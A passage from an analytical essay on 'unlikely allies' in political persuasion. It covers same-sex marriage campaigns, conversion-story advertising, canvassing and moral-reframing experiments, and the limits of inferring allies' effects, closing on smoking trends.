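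The amendment does not fully explain the twelve votes, because its sponsors had also postponed the vote until after the November elections. Three of the twelve, including Portman, were about to retire, and none of the others would face voters for at least two years. Saland and his colleagues, by contrast, had voted 17 months before their next election.

### Did they lead or follow?

The four New Yorkers were following opinion in their state. A Quinnipiac University poll in late May 2011, reported by Wockner, found 58% of New York voters in favour. The Siena Research Institute's *Tax Cap & Ethics are Voters’ Top 2 Session Priorities* (2011) puts support at 55% in June and shows no upward trend that spring. But the four were well ahead of their own party, since Quinnipiac found only 34% of New York Republicans in favour. That was up from 24% two years earlier, according to Towleroad (2009),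 so Republican opinion had begun to move before the senators did.

Portman was in a similar position. Ohioans had banned same-sex marriage in 2004 with 62% of the vote, but by early 2013 polls of the state ranged from an even split to a modest majority in favour. Most Republicans nationally still opposed same-sex marriage.

By 2022, Republican voters had become more supportive of same-sex marriage than their politicians. That May, 55% of Republicans told Gallup that same-sex marriage should be legal, yet fewer than a quarter of Republicans in either chamber voted for the Act. Legislators may have been worried about the minority who opposed same-sex marriage strongly enough to vote against them in a primary, as McDonald's voters had.

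The timing also does not suggest that the early endorsements did much to change Republican voters' minds. Republican support rose by about 15 points in the eleven years before *Obergefell* and by another 18 in the six years after it. The faster rise came once gay couples were marrying in every state and Donald Trump, as president-elect, had called the question settled. Experiments on party endorsements test more directly whether voters follow their leaders.

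### The decline since 2022

Republican support has since lost all the ground it gained after *Obergefell*:

| Year | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 22% | about half |
| 2015 | about 37% | about three-quarters |
| 2022 | 55% | 87% |
| 2024 | 46% | 83% |
| 2025 | 41% | 88% |
| 2026 | 37% | 87% |

The newest figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and the oldest from ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025). Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that Republican support has returned to its 2015 level. Support among all adults has fallen less, from 71% to 65%. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year, perhaps a third of them Republicans, so a four-point fall in one year could be chance, but an 18-point fall over four years is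 very unlikely to be.

Some Republicans who favoured same-sex marriage may have left the party instead of changing their minds. But if that were the whole explanation, support among all adults would have held steady, and support among independents would probably have risen. It fell by six points, so some people must have changed their minds.

Gallup connects the decline with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Semafor's *Support for same-sex marriage plateaus in US* (2024) notes that the decline began after midterm elections in which conservatives had attacked LGBTQ material in classrooms. Neither explanation is proven, but both fit the idea that voters respond to what their leaders are saying now. Portman, Mehlman and the twelve senators are not known to have withdrawn their support, but their endorsements did not prevent the decline once other conservatives began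 to speak against the wider cause. Creation care had the same problem when evangelical leaders publicly took opposing sides.

The decline in Republican support also complicates the argument about personal contact. Someone who came to support same-sex marriage because of a gay son still has that reason, so their support ought to last. The Republicans who turned against it after 2022 probably had weaker reasons for their earlier view, such as a sense that their party no longer opposed it.

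Laws protecting same-sex marriage have so far lasted better than support for it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal against *Obergefell* in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states have introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Most made little progress, though Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the court to overturn its ruling. If the court did so, New York could still marry same-sex couples under the law that the four Republicans helped pass, and the 2022 Act would require Idaho to recognise those marriages.

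## Telling how one changed one's mind: conversion stories in the marriage campaigns

In November 2009 Maine's voters repealed the state's new same-sex marriage law by 53% to 47%. On the same day and by the same margin, voters in Washington State kept a law that gave domestic partners the legal equivalent of marriage. The two results suggested that many people would grant gay couples the rights of marriage but not marriage itself.

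By March 2010, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost almost every popular vote on the subject. That month the main legal groups met with four foundations to revise their strategy. *Varieties of Constitutional Experience* (Hunter 2017) reports that they concluded they had made the least progress in persuading the public. Rival organisations agreed to share their polling, and Evan Wolfson's group, Freedom to Marry, coordinated the work.

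### Rights and commitment

Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, polled about 600 voters in each of the two states just after the 2009 votes. In *Moving the Middle on Marriage*, Erickson and Kessler (2010) focused on "the middle", people who wanted some legal recognition for gay couples but not marriage. This group made up 47% of the Maine sample, and 79% of them had voted to repeal the marriage law.

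Most were not hostile to gay people. Two-thirds had a close friend or relative who was gay, and 78% thought a gay person could go to heaven. But only 32% agreed with the Maine campaign's slogan that "separate is not equal", and only 22% thought denying gay couples marriage was discrimination. When the pollsters asked whether gay couples were trying to join marriage or change it, 55% said change.

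Erickson and Kessler's explanation was that these voters thought of marriage as a lifelong commitment, while campaigners had been describing it as a set of legal rights. An Oregon poll reported in *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson, 2011) fits this explanation. In it, 72% of Oregonians said "couples like you" marry to acknowledge their love and commitment publicly. When asked why same-sex couples might want to marry, 42% said for rights and benefits, and 22% did not know. A campaign that listed tax advantages and hospital visits therefore confirmed a suspicion that gay couples wanted something different from marriage than straight couples did. It also invited the reply that a civil union would provide the same benefits.

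The Maine poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone the equality argument had persuaded to support same-sex marriage by election day counted as a supporter, not as part of the middle, so the argument was bound to look ineffective among those who remained. Erickson and Kessler acknowledged in a note that researchers should ideally identify such people at the start of a campaign and follow them through it.

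Hunter describes a better test, a 2011 survey experiment by Erin Adam and Betsy Cooper in Washington State. They gave each respondent an introduction that praised equality, warned of "special rights" or was neutral, then asked about an anti-discrimination law that covered sexual orientation. The equality introduction did not increase support for the law. Among people who opposed legal recognition for gay couples, it produced more opposition than the warning about special rights did. However, the experiment concerned discrimination rather than marriage and did not test a message about love.

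The evidence that talk of commitment worked was mostly correlational. Third Way surveyed Washington voters again after the state's 2012 referendum on marriage and found that only 26% of those who thought gay couples mainly wanted rights had voted for same-sex marriage (Belonsky, 2012, *Survey Says Love Trumps Rights In Marriage Equality Messaging*). People who already liked gay couples may simply have credited them with better motives.

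Campaigners also needed an answer to the most successful advertisement for Proposition 8, in which a little girl tells her mother she learned at school that she can marry a princess. Third Way's researchers thought it worked because parents feared losing control over what their children learned. In November 2011 they gave the state campaigns a confidential report, which BuzzFeed News' *How Marriage Equality Supporters Beat The "Princess" Ad* (2012) published. The report advised the campaigns to say that children learn their values at home, to mention protections for religious liberty, and to give people "permission to change their minds" by featuring a speaker who had changed his own.

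### The parts of a conversion story

The written message that did best in Third Way's small-group research took the form of a statement by a man named Bill Stevens. It has most of the parts of a conversion story:

1. The speaker resembles the people he addresses. Stevens is a married man with children.
2. He admits an earlier doubt, having been "brought up thinking that marriage was between a man and a woman".
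3. Something changes his mind, usually an event or a relationship. This is the weakest part of the message, since Stevens only says he came to realise that gay people are born that way. He supports this with an argument: nobody would choose "that harder path".
4. He keeps his old values. He honours his own wedding vows and teaches his children the Golden Rule and not to judge others.
5. He reaches a new conclusion, in favour of marriage for gays and lesbians.

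The first part gives the listener an example of someone like him who holds the new view. The admission of doubt shows that the speaker does not despise people who still have doubts. The event makes the speaker's change of mind look like something he learned. The fourth part probably matters most to a religious or conservative listener, because it lets him change his position on marriage without deciding that his parents or his church taught him badly about everything else.

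Hunter calls these stories the marriage campaign's first credible moral argument. Opponents told voters that a good person must condemn homosexuality. Converts offered viewers another way to be good, and asked them only to allow gay couples to marry, not to approve of homosexuality.

Participants in Third Way's groups said they identified with Stevens's journey, but the idea they found most compelling was that parents teach core values at home. A man who had supported same-sex marriage all his life could have made that argument too. The participants were also rating a message, and their ratings don't show that it changed their minds.

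### A Minnesota advertisement, line by line

In 2012 Minnesotans voted on whether to add a ban on same-sex marriage to the state constitution. On 18 September the campaign against the ban launched its first television ad, a 30-second spot featuring John and Kim Canny, a married couple from the suburb of Savage. The ad identified them as Catholics and Republicans. Minnesota's Catholic bishops were among the ban's leading supporters. Helgeson (2012) reports in *Marriage amendment opponents launch first ad* that the campaign planned to spend about $500,000 on airing the ad, and quotes most of the lines below.

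"Marriage is really important to me," John says. Viewers who suspect the campaign wants to change marriage therefore hear first from a husband who values it as it is.

"I didn't really think a lot about same-sex marriage" takes the place of the admitted doubt, but it is a very small admission. In *What if government tried to tell your son or daughter whom not to marry?*, an article for Minnesota Public Radio, Canny and Canny (2012) wrote that when they married, neither would have had a good answer to a question about same-sex marriage. They had gone from no settled opinion to a settled one, which is a smaller change than a reversal and perhaps easier for an undecided viewer to copy.

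Kim then describes the relationship that changed them, with a lesbian couple in the neighbourhood who had adopted a son. The couple "taught all of us in our little suburban world", she says, as quoted in MPR News' *Group against marriage amendment airs first ad* (2012). She admits her inexperience by calling her world little, but doesn't accuse viewers of the same. The Cannys say that such couples want to marry for the same reasons they did, love and responsibility. This is the commitment message, delivered by people whom viewers would be unlikely to suspect of wanting the legal benefits for themselves.

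John says the family had "some good discussions" and that the neighbours "didn't faze" his daughter "at all". "In our daughter's world," he says, "her normal is so much different than ours". These lines counter the princess advertisement, in which a child also learns about gay couples. The Cannys' daughter learns from neighbours her parents know, and talks to her parents about it.

At the end Kim encourages viewers to keep wrestling with the question. "And when you do," John says, "vote no." The request was modest, because state law would still ban same-sex marriage if the amendment failed. A Catholic could therefore vote no without endorsing gay marriage. In their article the Cannys also gave a conservative reason to vote no, arguing that the amendment was "too much government intrusion" into people's lives.

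Some converts had gone further than the Cannys. Stacey Fitts, a Republican who had voted against same-sex marriage in Maine's legislature in 2009, campaigned for it in 2012. But his statement in ACLU (2012) was about individual liberty and religious freedom, not about how he had changed his mind.

The campaigns were open about keeping gay people in the background. Matt McTighe, who managed the Maine campaign and is gay, said in Bangor Daily News' *What's missing from pro-gay marriage TV ads?* (2012) that an ad that met his own emotional needs might not change a typical voter's mind. Hunter thinks that by stressing how closely gay couples resembled conventional married ones, campaigners gave up the chance to argue for other kinds of family.

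### Barack Obama's evolution

President Barack Obama's was the best-known conversion story of 2012, though he was only partly an unlikely ally. Most Democrats already favoured same-sex marriage, but he had opposed it in his campaigns for the Senate and the presidency. In October 2010 he began to say his views were "evolving". On 9 May 2012 he told Robin Roberts of ABC News that same-sex couples should be able to marry.

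Obama's account has all five parts. He spoke as a husband and father who had talked with "friends and family and neighbors". He admitted that he had thought civil unions would be enough, and that he had been sensitive to the traditions and religious beliefs that the word "marriage" evoked for many people, as MPR News' *Obama: Same-sex marriage should be legal* (2012) reported. The people who changed his mind included staff members in "incredibly committed monogamous relationships" who were raising children, and gay soldiers who could not marry. His daughters had friends with same-sex parents and saw no reason to treat those parents differently. He invoked the Golden Rule and his Christian faith. He concluded that "for me personally" it was important to affirm that same-sex couples should be able to marry, as quoted in ABC News' *PM Note* (2012).

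By Hunter's count, he mentioned his family, friends and neighbours seven times, religious belief five times and couples raising children four times, but never benefits such as Social Security. She adds that he did not use the language of equality, which is not quite right, because he said near the beginning that gay Americans should be treated "fairly and equally". He also mentioned hospital visits three times, so he kept some of the older argument about rights.

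Wolfson had recommended this kind of interview five months earlier. In Salon's *Secrets of Obama's evolution* (2014), Marc Solomon of Freedom to Marry recounts that Wolfson met Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to the president, in December 2011. Wolfson suggested that Obama sit down for a conversational interview, talk about gay couples he knew, and describe the journey he and his wife had taken. He advised against a campaign event or a joint statement. Jarrett did not say what she would recommend. Solomon had an interest in showing his organisation's influence, but the interview closely resembled the advice.

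Obama's account also left out the political pressure on him. Freedom to Marry had spent the spring campaigning for the Democratic platform to endorse same-sex marriage, and 22 Democratic senators had agreed. Three days before the interview, Vice President Joe Biden said on television that he was "absolutely comfortable" with same-sex couples marrying. ABC News' *Obama: 'I Think Same-Sex Couples Should Be Able to Get Married'* (2012) mentioned this growing pressure in its first sentence.

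Obama's opinion may not have changed much. As a candidate for the Illinois Senate in 1996, he had signed a questionnaire saying that he favoured legalising same-sex marriage. His adviser David Axelrod wrote in his memoir *Believer* (2015) that Obama had supported it privately before 2008 and hidden this for political reasons. Obama replied that Axelrod was confusing his personal feelings with his position on the policy. If Axelrod was right, the main change between 2008 and 2012 was in what Obama was prepared to say.

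The same week, Third Way published advice for other politicians called *How to Change Your Public Position on Marriage*. It said that "the journey is as important as the destination" and that a sincere story would make a change of position look like a strength. It also warned against telling people that gay couples did not threaten their marriages, because this could sound like mockery. Bill Stevens had made almost the same claim, but about his own marriage rather than other people's.

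The memo's advice was to be honest, but such advice gives listeners a reason to be cautious. By May 2012, a Democratic politician could please most of his party by following a published outline.

### The four votes of November 2012

Supporters of same-sex marriage won all four of that autumn's ballot contests:

| State | What voters decided | For same-sex marriage | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | To allow same-sex marriage | 53% | 47% |
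| Maryland | To keep a law allowing it | 52% | 48% |
| Washington | To keep a law allowing it | 54% | 46% |
| Minnesota | Not to ban it in the constitution | 51% | 47% |

(In Minnesota, blank ballots made up the rest and counted as votes against the ban.)

Third Way claimed a large share of the credit. "Our efforts worked," it says in *Marriage Equality*, an account of its own campaign. But all four states used its research, which leaves no similar contest without it to compare them with. The campaigns also differed from earlier ones in more than their advertisements. Hunter cites an estimate that supporters spent $42 million. The main committee in favour in Maine raised about $359,000 in April and May, while its main opponent raised nearly $10,000, according to Bangor Daily News' *Supporters of same-sex marriage outraise opponents 36 to 1* (2012). Hundreds of canvassers went from door to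 door. Obama had endorsed the cause, and his re-election brought out voters who had stayed at home in 2009.

The campaigns against marriage equality may have changed too. Political Research Associates' *New report finds rights changed messaging led 2012 victories marriage equality* (2013) reports that fewer than half of their 2012 advertisements warned of harm to children, which had been their most effective theme in 2008. But according to BuzzFeed News, they ran much the same advertisements as before. If the first account is right, supporters had an easier argument to answer than they had prepared for.

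Maine voted on the same question in 2009 and 2012, which allows a rough comparison. Support rose by about six points between the two votes. In Gallup's national polls, support rose by ten points over roughly the same period, from 40% to 50%. Most Americans saw none of these advertisements, so the national trend alone could explain Maine's result. The stories may still have helped supporters keep their lead against opponents' advertising, but the vote totals can't show whether they did.

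### Experiments on canvassing

After Proposition 8 passed, gay-rights canvassers in California began asking people how they had voted and why. According to Freedom to Marry's *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations*, they held 40,000 such conversations in the first year. The method became known as deep canvassing.

In December 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that one conversation of this kind, lasting about 20 minutes, had increased voters' support for same-sex marriage. They claimed that the effect lasted for months if the canvasser was gay, and that it spread to other members of the household. "You forget the message, but you remember the messenger," LaCour said in UCLA Health's *As gay marriage gains voter acceptance, UCLA–Columbia study illuminates one possible reason*.

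The following May, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that the data closely matched an older national survey. The survey company LaCour had named had no record of the work. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper. LaCour admitted misdescribing his funding but stood by the results. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether canvassing works.

Broockman and Kalla then ran a real test, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in Miami. The canvassers talked with a randomly chosen group about transgender people for about ten minutes, and with the rest about recycling. Voters in the first group became about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the difference was still there three months later. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after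 hearing arguments against it. Canvassers who were not transgender succeeded as well as those who were, so the messenger's identity was not essential here.

In these conversations, the canvassers asked each voter to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether a transgender person might feel the same. The voter did much of the talking, whereas viewers of the Cannys' advertisement watched a stranger explain his own change of mind.

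Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) came closer to separating the effect of stories from that of arguments. Its three experiments, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first experiment, conversations about immigrants using only arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvasser and voter also exchanged stories, without judging each other, reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical voter from the 50th percentile of attitudes to about the 53rd. This is far smaller than the change in Miami, but the study was larger.

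The stories in these conversations did not have to be about someone changing their mind. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, the same two researchers found the best support for telling voters about the experiences of someone in the group concerned. If this also holds for television, the Canny advertisement was useful more for what it told viewers about the neighbours than for showing how the Cannys changed.

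### Does the conversion itself persuade?

Benjamin Lyons and three colleagues tested the effect of a convert's message in *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019). They used video of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had opposed genetically modified crops but now supported them. Among about 650 American adults, some saw Lynas argue for the crops without mentioning his past, while others saw him explain that he had changed sides. The second version made viewers more favourable to the crops.

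Viewers found Lynas's arguments stronger when he described his conversion, and the researchers concluded that this explained the effect. Viewers did not find him more credible, so the results did not support the usual explanation, that a convert seems more honest because he has admitted a mistake and offended his old friends. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the video, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

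Viewers may also have rated the arguments as strong because the video had already persuaded them. A convert also naturally explains why he gave up his old belief, so he answers objections that an ordinary advocate may never mention. A lifelong supporter of the crops who answered the same objections in the same way might have been as persuasive. To find out, researchers would need to compare Lynas with such a speaker.

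A conversion story probably persuades mainly by making its arguments seem stronger. That fits Third Way's groups, whose members liked Bill Stevens's journey but were most impressed by his point about values taught at home. It fits the 2020 canvassing experiment less well, since arguments alone had no effect in it, but the topics differed. Attitudes to immigrants involve feelings about a group of people, and a story may be needed before people will consider the arguments. Few people feel that way about a crop, so arguments about its safety may meet less resistance.

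## Arguing from the other side's values

Bill Stevens based his case for same-sex marriage on his wedding vows and the Golden Rule, which many opponents of same-sex marriage also honoured. An advocate can argue this way without having changed her mind. In moral reframing, she finds out what her audience values, looks for a true reason for the policy based on one of those values, and states it in words the audience would use.

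Finding the reason is usually the hardest step, because it has to support the policy she actually wants. Colson's appeal to redemption did little to justify shorter sentences, so Right on Crime, which wanted fewer people in prison, also argued that prisons waste public money. All three campaigns translated their arguments in this way, and each translation left something out:

| Campaign | Usual argument | Translated argument | What the translation leaves out |
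|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons, for fiscal conservatives | Mass imprisonment is unjust, above all to black Americans | Prisons are a costly government programme that often fails | Racial disparities and repairing the damage to poor neighbourhoods |
| Prisons, for evangelicals | Prisoners have a right to humane treatment | God can redeem anyone, so the state should not write prisoners off | How long a sentence should be |
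| Marriage | Refusing gay couples a licence is discrimination | Gay couples want a lifelong commitment, which makes families and society more stable | Gay people who do not want to marry, and discrimination elsewhere |
| Smoking | Cigarettes kill the people who smoke them | Smoke harms nonsmokers and children who never accepted the risk | The smokers themselves |

Campaigners could not truthfully make the translated smoking argument until researchers had evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful.

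### The main experiments

Most experiments on moral reframing use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer applied this theory to the environment in 2013. As they recount in *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015), moral arguments for environmental protection in opinion pieces and video advertisements usually appealed to liberal values. But conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading an argument about purity, which treated pollution as contamination, than after one about harm.

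In the 2015 paper, 93 liberals each wrote a few sentences to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage. Writers who succeeded would enter a draw for $50. Even so, only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness. About a third attacked a conservative value, for instance by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. Similarly, only 8% of the 84 conservatives who wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language appealed to a liberal value.

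Feinberg and Willer then tested translated arguments of their own. Participants read a short article and rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale:

| Policy | Participants | Translated argument | Gain among the target audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | 258 | Uninsured people spread disease (purity) | Conservatives: 0.38 points more than with a fairness argument |
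| High military spending | 306 | The military helps poor people to advance (fairness) | Liberals: 0.52 more than with an argument from loyalty and authority |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Conservatives: 0.58 more than with a fairness argument, 0.52 more than with an article on skiing |
| English as official language | 278 | Immigrants would face less discrimination (fairness) | Liberals: 0.42 more than with an article on neckties |

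The skiing article gives a baseline for checking whether the patriotic argument won conservatives over or the fairness argument merely annoyed them. Conservatives who read about fairness were no more opposed than those who read about skiing, so the patriotic argument seems to have won some support. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.02 points.

These "conservatives" were also fairly mild. The figures are estimates for a participant one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, which in the marriage experiment is about 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. All the participants answered straight after reading, and nobody offered them a counter-argument.

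The marriage experiment tested a different message from the one the 2012 campaigns used. Its article described gay couples as "proud and patriotic Americans" who contribute to the economy, according to Stanford News (2015), whereas the campaigns talked about commitment. The experiment therefore supports the general method but provides little evidence about the Cannys' advertisement.

In a follow-up, Feinberg and Willer showed 339 conservatives some of the arguments for same-sex marriage that the liberals had written. The few that appealed to conservative values were no more persuasive than the rest. Liberals apparently found it hard to write a persuasive conservative argument even when they chose the right value. Unlikely allies may have a practical advantage here, because they have used the audience's moral language all their lives.

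Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tried the method on the 2016 presidential election. That August, 397 people read a message against Donald Trump. One version accused him of being disloyal to the country and dodging the draft, and the other accused him of treating Muslims unfairly. Conservatives who read about disloyalty rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 for those who read about unfairness.

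A matching study of Hillary Clinton, with 392 people, gave weaker results. Liberals who read that she had taken millions from Wall Street banks were less likely to say they would vote for her than liberals who read that she had failed American soldiers and an ambassador in Benghazi (63 versus 76). But the two groups were equally willing to accept her as president. Neither study had a neutral message, so it is unclear whether the attack that appealed to readers' own values lowered support or the other attack raised it. The two attacks also made different accusations, and conservatives in the other study may have thought draft-dodging a worse offence.

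The most realistic test took place in conversations between 1,034 voters and 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which supports abortion rights (Kalla, Levine and Broockman 2022, *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*). The canvassers listened for the values each voter mentioned and then, as WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion* describes, told a story of their own that drew on those values. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, but the study found only "some evidence" that they changed views on policy. Interest in acting can rise among people who already agree, so the study is better evidence that this approach mobilises supporters than that it converts opponents.

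An earlier study found that long conversations about abortion did not change attitudes. The added reframing may explain the improvement, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Replications and failures

Later results are mixed. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists five papers from 2014 onwards in which the method failed or worked only in part. In one, by Day and colleagues, it moved conservatives but not liberals. Feinberg and Willer suspect that study's one-sentence messages were too short. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports the opposite from an experiment on support for AI, where emphasising different moral values moved liberals but not conservatives.

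Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after they read brief arguments. Liberals responded only to arguments based on care and fairness, as the theory predicts, while conservatives also responded to arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity. If that is right, campaigners who address conservatives can keep their usual arguments and add ones that appeal to those other three values.

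Jansson and Strimling also cite an analysis of how American opinion moved on 74 moral issues over 44 years. The balance of care and fairness arguments for and against each position explained more than half of the variation in the speed of change, while arguments from the other three values explained little. This seems to conflict with some marriage campaigners' conclusion that talk of equality did not persuade people. But such talk may have little effect in the last months before a referendum and still change opinion over decades.

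Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues questioned the usual way of choosing which values to appeal to in *Red, blue, and morally alike* (June 2026). In three experiments on climate change with 3,455 people, they compared messages that matched a person's top value with messages based on a wrong guess about that value. Most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Matched messages modestly increased concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum, while wrong guesses backfired among moderates and conservatives. The paper is still a preprint, but *Green and good* (2025) also found that people judged a climate message less effective when its moral frame did not match their values.

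A campaigner who assumes that every Republican cares most about purity or patriotism may therefore do worse than one who never tries to appeal to Republicans' values. The Planned Parenthood canvassers avoided this mistake by listening to people first. The makers of a television advertisement can't listen to each viewer, so they have to rely on polling like Third Way's in Maine.

Jansson and Strimling cite a meta-analysis which found that messages matched to an audience's goals, beliefs and values can change attitudes and behaviour. The meta-analysis covers message matching in general, including commercial and health messages unrelated to politics, so it cannot establish how well moral reframing works on opponents.

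### Does the speaker have to belong to the audience's camp?

Most of these experiments used articles by an unnamed writer. Readers who saw their own values in an article may have assumed that someone on their side wrote it. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites earlier research suggesting that translated messages work partly for this reason. If so, some of the experiments measured the effect of an apparent ally as well as the effect of the argument.

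To separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source, researchers have to vary both. Kristin Hurst and Marc Stern did so in an online survey about fossil fuels, described in Ohio State University's *How to talk about the environment with people of either political leaning* (2020). One message praised patriotic companies and promised independence from "terrorist nations", and the other condemned corporations for exploiting the environment unfairly. According to this account, the patriotic message persuaded conservatives only when it appeared to come from a conservative organisation. A second Ohio State release uses "especially" instead of "only", which is a much weaker claim.

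The university's most striking figures come from one experiment, in which 49% of conservatives became more supportive after reading the patriotic message from a conservative group, compared with 29% of those who read the message about unfairness from a liberal group. The messages differed in both wording and source, so either could explain the gap.

The result has also proved hard to repeat. In a master's thesis, *Reframing Environmental Messages and the Role of Identity in Wider Appeal*, Chen (2026) showed 406 registered Democrats and Republicans a liberal or a conservative message from a liberal or a conservative source. Participants responded to the two messages about equally well, and their own party best predicted their reaction. Chen also notes that an earlier replication by Kim and colleagues found no effect of reframing on what people intended to do for the environment.

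Research on political candidates suggests that a speaker from the other party can win support by appealing to an audience's values. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,138 people on a fictional presidential candidate with a left-wing economic programme. He gained more support when he justified the programme by values such as loyalty and respect for tradition instead of equality and social justice. According to the published version, the gain came from conservatives and, unexpectedly, moderates.

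The candidate, Scott Miller, was a Democrat. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out that participants also read a description of his principles, which matched the values in his speech. Conservatives may have supported him because he seemed to believe what he was saying. This would explain why belonging to the audience's party helps but isn't essential. Voters have little reason to doubt that Grover Norquist means it when he makes a small-government argument, but a liberal who makes the same argument first has to convince them that he is sincere.

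### Does translation narrow the reform?

People's reasons for supporting a policy also affect when they think the job is done. For example, the liberal plan to spend prison savings in poor neighbourhoods gave way to the narrower version of justice reinvestment that critics attacked in 2013.

The translated argument made this outcome more likely. A legislator who believes prisons waste money can spend the savings on probation or return them to taxpayers without contradicting himself, whereas one who believes imprisonment has damaged poor neighbourhoods has a reason to spend them there.

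Defenders of translation reply that the fuller reform did not have the votes, and that a prisoner who goes home early benefits regardless of the legislator's motive. This is a good reply if the choice was between a narrow reform and none. Critics can answer that the two foundations left most of the public argument to conservatives, so nobody found out how much reform the original argument would have won.

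A transpartisan coalition is a partial solution, because each group can keep making its own case. Conservatives can talk about waste while liberals talk about neighbourhoods, as long as the liberals do not keep quiet to avoid upsetting their partners.

Narrowing also matters more for some reforms than for others. The reason behind a criminal justice reform influences the result, because a state can cut sentences by any amount and spend the savings in many ways. The reason matters less for marriage equality, because a marriage licence gives a couple the same rights whether legislators voted for fairness or for family stability.

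Even so, the marriage argument may not have changed other attitudes. Political Science Now's *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* summarises research arguing that most people who came to support same-sex marriage probably had not changed their view of gay relationships. Instead, activists had given them new criteria for judging the question. That made support easier to win, but it also meant that winning on marriage would not necessarily help gay people on other issues.

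Feinberg and Willer also worry that appealing to an opponent's values may strengthen those values. Someone who has learned to judge prisons by their cost may judge drug treatment in the same way. Their own article on health care associated uninsured people with dirt and infection, so it could have won support for the Affordable Care Act while making readers despise the people the law would help. The experiment measured support for that law and for universal health care, but not attitudes to uninsured people. *Green and good* looked for harm of this kind and found no evidence that matching a message to people's values worsened their view of outsiders, though its messages were about climate change and did not describe anyone as unclean.

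### Is it insincere?

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to imagine opening an environmental workshop for conservatives with one of two messages, one of which was patriotic. Most (73%) chose the patriotic message, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. One called it "too disingenuous" but admitted that it might be more effective in some communities.

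Even the people who chose the patriotic message felt slightly less comfortable and sincere about using it than about the liberal one (3.09 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). Few reported feeling dishonest or disgusted with themselves. The workshop was imaginary, so they never faced an audience that might ask whether they meant it.

Some of the participants can fairly be called insincere. One chose the patriotic message because he thought conservatives did not care about the poor and would probably applaud poor people's suffering. Another said he believed in the values the message mentioned, although he was not a conservative. Only the second could have answered questions about the message honestly, even though both would have read out the same words.

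An advocate can also honestly use a reason she does not hold herself. An atheist can tell an evangelical that the belief that God redeems sinners gives Christians a reason to care about prisoners. She is pointing out what follows from his belief, and he can check the reasoning for himself. She deceives him if she pretends to share the belief or says something about prisons that she knows is false.

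She may also mislead by leaving things out. Koop avoided this with the Southern Baptists by keeping condoms in his advice, so they could still see where he differed from them.

Many unlikely allies hardly face this problem, because they believe the translated argument. Colson thought that God could redeem prisoners, and Norquist sincerely objected to wasteful government. The liberals who helped fund conservative reformers did not have to make those arguments themselves.

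## How much of the change unlikely allies caused

An ally can be sincere and still make no difference to the outcome. Unlikely allies took part in all three campaigns, and smoking declined, the prison population fell and same-sex marriage became legal in every state. But people are more willing to break with their own side when opinion is already shifting, so some allies would probably have come forward even if they had no effect on the result.

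Suppose a Republican legislator privately favours same-sex marriage and decides to say so once 45% of her voters agree. Support starts at 35% and rises by two points a year for reasons unrelated to her. She speaks out after five years, and over the next five support rises to 55%. A before-and-after comparison would show a ten-point rise following her endorsement, but support would have risen just as much if she had kept quiet. To detect an ally's effect, researchers have to look for a change in the trend when the ally appears, compare places with and without one, or randomly assign people to hear from one.

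### Smoking

Adult smoking fell from 33% to 26% during Koop's term, but most of that fall could be expected from the earlier trend. An obituary of Koop in The Week gives these figures just after describing his crusade against cigarettes, as if the crusade explained the fall. The rate had been falling since at least 1965, when it was 42.4%. If the decline of 1965 to 1981 had continued, the rate would have reached 28% or 29% by 1989, depending on whether one assumes it fell by the same number of percentage points each year or by the same proportion. Only two or three of the seven points therefore need a further explanation.

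Higher prices account for some of the fall in smoking. In January 1983 Congress doubled the federal cigarette tax from 8 to 16 cents a pack, which raised the price by roughly 10%. Economists commonly estimate that a price rise of that size reduces the number of smokers by about 2%, which would have lowered the smoking rate by a little over half a percentage point. Manufacturers also raised their own prices faster than inflation during the 1980s.

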